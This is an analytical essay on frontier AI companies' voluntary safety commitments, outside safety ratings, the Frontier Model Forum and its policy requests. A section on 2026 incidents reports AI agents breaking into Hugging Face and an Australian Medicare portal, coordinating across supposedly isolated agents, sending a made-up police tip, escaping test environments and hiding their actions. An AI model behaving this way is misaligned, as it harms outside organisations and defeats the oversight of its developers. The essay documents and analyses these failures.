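The February 2026 rewrite went much further. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, mainly because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

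Anthropic gives other reasons in its February post. It found thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the think tank RAND considered the strictest security standard it had described currently unachievable.

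This is close to what the racing model predicts, but in the model a careful company gives up because a fast rival is already taking its customers. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and that it is preparing for it. It also says that it met the ASL-3 standard by itself at a reasonable cost. It gave up a promise about future safeguards, most of which it had never defined, so calling the change a broken pledge would overstate it. The change is still a loss, because a promise to pause is worth most at the levels where keeping it would be expensive.

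Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can do the work of its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

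The rewrite reduced what Anthropic had promised to do about risks but made the company more open about them. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review the reports. It has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI had already allowed for a similar adjustment in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025)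 reported that critics objected to the clause.

The same update removed persuasion, such as the mass manipulation of voters, from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed out that the framework's first version had set a critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their beliefs. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation by December 2025, so the leading developers were not all moving in the same direction.

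### Whether leaders can converge downwards

The five firms in the first section scored 9, 8, 7, 3 and 1 out of ten for care. If the firm at 8 adopted OpenAI's clause, it could loosen its safeguards to any level above 3 once the firm at 3 released a high-risk model, or to any level above 1 if the firm at 1 released one. If the firms at 9 and 7 also adopted the clause, all three could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful firm with a high-risk model.

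OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, though one of them is weaker than it sounds. For a danger like biological weapons, where one unguarded model is enough, a second adds little to the overall risk. A company could therefore honestly conclude that loosening its safeguards does no further harm. That reasoning fails if its own model is more capable than the rival's, or if the danger is that the model itself will do something its developer never authorised. The requirement to announce the change is probably the strongest deterrent, because few companies want to tell the public that they are becoming less careful.

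Under its policy, Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. An industry safety body could help, as in the repeated race, by showing its members what their rivals are doing. But "all competitors" will include xAI and DeepSeek if they build such models, and the Forum cannot vouch for them because they are not members.

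Anthropic seems to expect industry bodies to do part of what its own pledge used to do. It now hopes to advance its industry-wide recommendations partly through advocacy in industry groups, which is a form of policy influence. It also says that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and that they should avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. Its concern for smaller developers counts a little against the suspicion that Anthropic wants an entry barrier, although such a statement is easy to make.

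Leading developers can also raise their own standards, and in 2026 a security failure did more than any rival's framework to make OpenAI do so. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. It admits that the new requirements slow its releases. These are OpenAI's own statements, but they describe restrictions and delays that a company trying only to look careful would prefer to avoid.

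Governments have meanwhile continued to collect pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two of the six are not Forum members, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are, did not sign. In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, joined a "Paris call", agreeing to allow some independent testing and give early warnings of danger. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral had made a similar pledge at Seoul in 2024 but had not published the framework it promised there by December 2025.

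## Outside assessments of what the companies do

Three groups of researchers have graded AI companies on safety, mostly from public material. All three graded both members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, so we can compare the two. One group has graded companies several times, which gives some idea of whether the least careful ones are catching up.

### Who graded whom

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and label AI-generated images. Nine more companies signed over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. For example, a company got a point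 for empowering its trust and safety team if it named the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

Two of the researchers first independently scored every company and gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 76%. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

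*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, grades the twelve safety frameworks that companies published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers looked only at the text of each framework, and gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". They call their criteria aspirational, which partly explains the low scores.

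The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

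| | White House promises | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 30 | 65 | 37 |
| Best | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) |
| Average | 53.3% | 19% | 1.27 (about a D+) |
| Worst | Apple, 13.3% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had five months to publish anything that would count. Its score still shows that a company may not do these things even when it can afford to.

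The frameworks look much better in METR's count of common elements than in SaferAI's scores. Meta's framework contains all nine of METR's elements, but SaferAI gave it 21%. METR checked whether each element was present, whereas SaferAI also checked how fully the company described it and how firmly the company committed to it.

### What the companies answered

SaferAI's study and the White House study both used documents, not surveys. But several companies had already published accounts of how they were keeping their promises to the White House, and Wang and colleagues disputed some of them. Meta counted its published material on its models' abilities and limits as sharing information with companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that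 the scheme covered its AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute sends companies 35 questions. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and one of the 37 criteria is whether a company can stop people from retraining a model in ways that disable its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download it. But openness does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and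 both scored more than twice as high.

### Members against non-members

Forum members did better on average in all three studies.

| | Members' average | Non-members' average | Lowest member | Highest non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises | 74.4% (6 firms) | 40.7% (10 firms) | Amazon and Meta, 66.7% | IBM, 53.3% |
| Safety frameworks | 24.0% (6 firms) | 14.2% (6 firms) | Amazon and Microsoft, 18% | G42, 24% |
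| AI Safety Index | 2.07 (4 firms) | 0.64 (5 firms) | Meta, 1.32 | Z.ai, 0.88 |

In the White House study, the six members earned 134 of a possible 180 points (74%) and the ten others earned 122 of 300 (41%). The members' framework scores of 34, 33, 21, 20, 18 and 18 total 144, and the others' scores of 24, 16, 16, 11, 10 and 8 total 85. The index does not grade Amazon or Microsoft. The other four members have a combined score of 8.27, compared with 3.20 for the five non-members.

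A little of the gap between members and non-members in the White House study comes from giving points for membership itself. One question was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and seven companies got the point, largely because they were members of the Forum. Those members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Other questions narrowed the gap, because companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, which helped non-members most. Without the forum question and the four labelling questions, members have 104 of 150 points and non-members have 86 of 250, a gap of 35 percentage points instead of 34.

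The gap is real, but the study compares very different kinds of company. The non-members include Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask a company that mostly does not develop models how it protects them from theft. None of the frontier developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, had signed the White House promises.

G42, a non-member, scored higher than four of the six members, but SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write its framework. Without G42, the non-members' average falls from 14.2% to 12.2%. Expert help may be able to lift a non-member's framework above those of Google and Meta, in which case the Forum could help other companies in the same way. Alternatively, G42 may have scored well because SaferAI knew its own criteria. Membership doesn't guarantee a good framework. On identifying risks, which is close to the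 centre of the Forum's work, Microsoft scored 7%, tied with Cohere and Naver for the lowest score.

The index is the best source for the most important comparison, between Forum members and non-members, because it includes xAI and the leading Chinese developers. On testing for danger, the four members received three C+s and a D+, while the five non-members received one D- and four Fs. The members' lead is smaller on current harms, which covers how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies handle incidents, privacy and military work. Meta, a member, received a D- in that area, while the non-members Alibaba and Z.ai each received a C-.

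### Whether the lowest scores have risen

Only the Future of Life Institute has graded companies often enough to show a trend. It has published four editions, and the table compares the first with the two most recent. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
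|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The highest grade rose from C to C+ and stayed there, while the lowest went from F to D- and back to F. Between the last two editions, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept theirs. In December, the institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported that the top performers were pulling further ahead.

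The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C on the scorecard, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its decline may be tiny. The text of the same report gives it a C+. The lowest-scoring companies fell further. A D is worth 1.0, so if the institute also rounded down in December, xAI has dropped from at least 1.0 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from at least 1.0 to 0.47.

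Some of this may have little to do with how careful the companies were. The institute added two criteria in 2026, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. xAI also stopped answering the survey. But in giving xAI an F for current harms, reviewers cited reports of people using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

The choice of companies also affects the scores. When the institute added Mistral, the lowest score fell from 0.47 to 0.33 and the average from 1.39 to 1.27, although no company had done anything differently. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its sample, and stayed in only because it was still investing heavily. It is debatable whether DeepSeek mattered enough at that moment to count toward the safety floor, though it released a new model soon afterwards.

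Even with those allowances, these grades show no sign that the industry's lowest safety standards have risen. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still have not published a safety framework, and all four release models that anyone can download.

The leading companies also have gaps. None of the nine had run a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with its flagship model and others without it, to see whether the model helps people do real harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their earlier promises to pause, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. All four are Forum members. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary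 system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement for it.

### Documents in place of conduct

All three groups mostly graded what companies had written, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. In the White House study, a company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence. Ten of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Some may have had weak security, and others may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves.

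The grades can also be too high. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts that xAI promised to publish its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and in August xAI published a final version without them. SaferAI's method could not have caught the broken promise, because it scores every framework on the assumption that the company will follow it. That assumption may become safer in California, which can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

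The graders also chose criteria that reward disclosure. In the White House study, seven of the 30 points were for public reporting and only three were for protecting models from theft. Meta earned none of those three and still scored 66.7%. Ten of the index's 37 criteria concern sharing information, and one of them is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence could lose credit for not endorsing that statement, even if it tested its models very thoroughly.

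Different weights would produce a different order. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, explaining that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker that also considered safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. I would trust each ranking only for the question it was designed to answer.

The assessments are less independent of one another than they look. The institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks using criteria that SaferAI developed and evidence that SaferAI helped supply. If both rank Anthropic and OpenAI first on frameworks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate studies would be.

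### How much of the gap is the Forum's doing

Some or all of the gap could be a selection effect, since the Frontier Model Forum says it looks for members with a "proven commitment to AI safety and security".

In the White House study, longer-standing Forum members scored higher. The four founders earned 94 of 120 points, or 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for seven months when the evidence period ended, earned 67%. But the founders set up the Forum partly because they were already working on these problems, so the same pattern would appear even if membership made no difference.

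Meta is the most encouraging case. It joined in May 2024, received an F that November, and improved in both of the later editions in the table, while xAI, which stayed outside, fell to an F. Both companies faced the February 2025 Paris deadline for publishing a framework, so the deadline alone does not explain why they diverged. But there are no grades from before Meta joined, because the first edition came out six months afterwards. The Future of Life Institute also hopes its grades will put pressure on companies' reputations, and Meta, a large company with an F and a lot of press coverage, might have improved for that reason.

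The scores could also make the Forum look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum intended its technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. A member that used the reports to write better documents would score higher even if it tested its models no differently. Critics who think the Forum mainly provides reputational cover would expect members to improve their documents without changing their testing.

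Other kinds of help would not show up in the scores. If one member privately warned another about a way around its safeguards, and the second company fixed the problem, neither would gain a point. If a non-member such as Cohere or Naver learned something from a Forum report, the gap between members and non-members would shrink, and the Forum would look less useful even though it had helped.

It is just as hard to blame the Forum. All four members in the index have loosened their promises to pause, but the racing model predicts that companies will do this under pressure from less careful rivals, and we don't know whether the four would have done it sooner without the Forum. The low grades of xAI and DeepSeek don't count against the Forum, because it has no authority over them.

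The index has now graded several companies outside the Forum more than once. If one of them, such as xAI, joined, researchers could make the before-and-after comparison that is missing for Meta.

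## The 2026 security incidents as a test of shared practice

The outside graders mostly had to rely on what companies wrote about themselves, but in 2026 there was also evidence of what went wrong in practice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 incidents disclosed between July and October by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all members of the Frontier Model Forum. In these incidents, the companies' AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company. The article's author thinks the true number is over 80, but co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in a large number.

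### What happened, and when the companies knew

From 7 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), reconstructed from a talk OpenAI gave, the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face's announcement.

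OpenAI could have known earlier that something was wrong. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack first appeared in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that an outage on 4 July alerted staff, who fixed the immediate problem and continued training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also reached other outside companies.

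Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to TechRadar, nobody noticed for 72 days, which puts the discovery in late September.

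Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Meta is the fourth company on TechRadar's list, but the list includes actions that stayed inside a company, so Meta's inclusion does not show that its agents entered anyone else's systems.

### The Medicare portal

We know most about the delay in Australia, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent copied non-public statistics and looked at internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached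 patient records.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office until the public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

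OpenAI did not learn of the breach until more than half of the 97 days had passed. It found the breach while searching the records of billions of test and training runs, in a review it had started after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might never have noticed.

The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI had a written record of the breach, yet sent its notice to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. There is no evidence that Altman knew about the breach at the time, but a company with that kind of access could have found a more suitable contact. An assistant minister complained that the notice was not timely, complete or sent to the right place,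 according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

The government was responsible for the last 14 days. Services Australia took about 36 hours to open the email and four more days to confirm the weakness. It first rated the incident as low impact. On 18 September one of its security managers planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. OpenAI had also volunteered the information. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

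OpenAI's practice has improved since. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models live during tests, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). If Kwon is right, OpenAI has dealt with the longest part of the delay without a law requiring it to, though only after two public embarrassments.

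The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered whether AI companies should have to notify the government and whether existing penalties were enough, among other questions. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Another was to explore protections for companies that come forward, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

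A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach does not shorten the time it takes to discover one. In the Medicare case, a 48-hour deadline would have removed about 27 of the 29 days after discovery and none of the 54 before it. OpenAI, which searched its records, would have had to report, while a company that never searched would not. The law would therefore also need to require monitoring.

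On the day it published the recommendations, the Australian government announced plans to require frontier developers to keep security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government has not yet defined an incident or set a reporting deadline. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach. The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

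### What the members had in common

A careless outside tester shared by the Forum's members could explain at most some of the failures. Anthropic's tests went wrong through a misunderstanding with a partner. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described incidents involving the test provider Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests, and the Medicare agent was working on an internal research task, so a shared contractor explains neither breach.

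Late detection is more likely to be the common weakness. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks to discover another case.

All of these cases also happened inside companies during training or testing, where the Forum's admission criteria do little. The Forum requires internal reviews for releases, but nobody was about to release the Medicare agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. A company could meet all the criteria and still get no alert when an agent in training enters someone else's server.

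The four companies had been warned about the general problem. In May 2026 METR published an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some agents escaped test environments or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR is not part of the Forum, so the best-documented warning to several members came from outside it.

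These four companies also had the four highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index. Their failures are therefore a reason to think less of the best firms' practice, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the safety floor. xAI and DeepSeek are not on TechRadar's list, but that is only weak evidence that their agents behave better, because a company may not look for incidents or may not disclose the ones it finds.

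### Whether the Forum passed on a warning

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum wrote that its members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many warnings members had shared or give an example of one that changed what a member did.

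The agreement may also fit these incidents badly. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as tricks that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts by someone to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, which include cyberattacks and acting autonomously

A model breaking into someone else's system is the reverse of the second kind. A member could have reported such a break-in under the third kind, but sharing is voluntary and the published description does not mention incidents or near misses.

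The Frontier Model Forum had seen the gap and published a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response on 12 May 2026, the month OpenAI's trouble began. That brief was still the latest entry on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page at the end of June. News coverage since the July breach cites no Forum statement about the incidents, and no public record shows that members warned each other about them through the Forum's information-sharing arrangement.

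The Forum's members may have shared information within hours without the public knowing, because the arrangement is confidential. There is good reason for this, since a public account of a weakness could help an attacker before other companies had fixed it. But the Forum could report afterwards that it had circulated, say, three warnings in July, without describing them. Until it does, its supporters have no public evidence of sharing in the case where it should have mattered most.

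Sharing could not have prevented much of this. OpenAI could not warn anyone about the Medicare breach in June or July because it did not know about it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI already knew about the 4 July outage but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. At most, a warning could have prompted Anthropic or Google to check their own test environments a couple of weeks sooner.

Anthropic ran a check of that kind after the Hugging Face attack. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. OpenAI's public disclosure would have been enough to prompt the search, whether or not a private warning came first.

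Other companies did not think the existing arrangements were enough. On 4 August a group of over 120 organisations led by Nvidia, which is not a Forum member, proposed an exchange for confidentially reporting AI security incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the Linux Foundation's announcement as saying there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing such failures. The Forum's agreement binds six companies, so that statement can be true even if the agreement is useful. Unlike the Forum's published categories, the draft proposal includes prompt notice to affected organisations and near misses, such as OpenAI's on 4 July.

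### How much credit the response deserves

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's missed warnings come from the 37-page technical report it published on 26 August. A company interested only in its reputation would have left them out. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account. It promised to tighten limits on internet access, increase monitoring, and pause certain activity when staff cannot quickly explain an alert. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*.

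OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They write in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. Most companies give less access than this after a failure.

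However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the earlier incidents in training, although the behaviour had been developing since May. The investigation could explain how the agents cooperated, but it was badly placed to find out why they had learned to behave that way. In late July, before the findings came out, METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data.

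Existing laws would not have forced OpenAI to accept even this. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said in July that the public was relying on OpenAI's "goodwill" to learn what was happening, and the Medicare case two months later largely proved him right.

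Voluntary practice did not keep governments from pursuing binding rules, at least in Australia. The Australian government was already writing national AI standards before the Medicare breach, so the breach did not create its plan for a law, but it probably made those standards stricter or sped them up. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government for ways to slow development if necessary. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation and concludes that the incidents damaged trust.

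OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Such a duty would cause them some embarrassment but little expense, and it would bind rivals that currently disclose nothing. The Australian bill's provisions for independent evaluation and a regulator able to impose heavy penalties would cost them more, so their positions on those provisions will be better evidence of what they want.

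## What the bodies ask governments for, and who pays for lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum has not published a request for any legal duty, although OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome a reporting duty in Australia. The Forum's own list of publications, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, contains five comments to US federal bodies and one piece of testimony to Congress.

### Forty-nine requests

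Four of the comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary guidance, or to the AI institute it houses. That institute was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The fifth went to the White House, which had asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Meserole gave the testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

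The six documents contain 49 requests. The table sorts them by what the Forum wanted.

| Document | Binding duty | Voluntary standard or cooperation | Public funding | Liability or secrecy protection | Technical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of powerful models, September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chemical and biological AI, December 2024 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| AI Action Plan, March 2025 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
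| AI testing standard, September 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AI agents, March 2026 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| House testimony, June 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 0 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 28 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Eight of the 28 pieces of technical advice are calls for more research, and counting those as requests for money would give 15 requests for funding and 20 pieces of advice. The table also leaves out Meserole's call for a parallel effort against adversarial distillation, because he did not say what the government should do. His call is the closest the Forum has come to asking for a rule, and such a rule would mostly bind companies outside the Forum.

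The bodies' technical advice is typically narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) recommends research into whether a general chatbot could help someone use a specialised biological design tool. The requests for money are also specific. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) to the White House asks for continued support for national security testing, including testbeds at Sandia National Laboratories. It also asks for closer work with foreign institutes such as the UK's.

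The absence of requests for binding duties is less damning than it looks, because NIST cannot impose duties on AI companies and commenters had no reason to ask it for them. The Forum had two real opportunities to ask for binding duties, the Action Plan and the testimony, and in both it supported voluntary arrangements. It told the White House that companies benefit from voluntary programmes in which government experts test models before and after release.

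### Advice that could lower the bar

Technical advice can still make a standard easier or harder to meet. The Forum's most persistent theme is marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a search engine gives the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is low. The Forum raised this idea in its comments of September 2024, December 2024 and September 2025.

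Suppose a novice gets through 10% of the steps towards a dangerous pathogen with a search engine and 40% with a new AI model. The model's marginal risk is 30 percentage points. If a careless developer then releases an unguarded model that also gets people to 40%, every later model will look safer on paper, and a company with an equally capable one can report a marginal risk of zero. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a high-risk model rests on similar reasoning.

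In its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to say explicitly whether it meant developers to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with the alternatives available to an attacker. NIST's draft already told developers to make that comparison, and another federal agency had defined marginal risk in its own report. The Forum also wrote that absolute risk may be the better measure for some harms, such as bias.

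The Forum made its first request for secrecy in the same comment. NIST's draft advised developers to share their safety testing methods and results in enough detail for others to reproduce the tests. The Forum asked for a clearer warning that too much openness could help attackers, and that published test questions could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. It suggested publishing some questions and keeping the rest private.

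Those are real problems, and the compromise is sensible. But the companies would decide what to hide, and outside graders already struggle to tell careful companies from ones that write well. Letting an independent body see the hidden questions would address both concerns. The Forum's example mentions external validation only for the published part.

Other advice would make testing more expensive. The Forum has twice urged NIST to insist on experts for biological threats, and by September 2025 it was recommending microbiologists, virologists and biochemists with advanced degrees and hands-on laboratory experience. A company that wanted the weakest possible standard would have no reason to ask for this. The requirement could help large companies keep out competitors, since Google can find a virologist more easily than a start-up can, although a start-up could hire one for a few weeks. I don't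 think the request supports the critics much, because anyone testing whether a model could help make a virus ought to consult a virologist.

### From company practice to international standard

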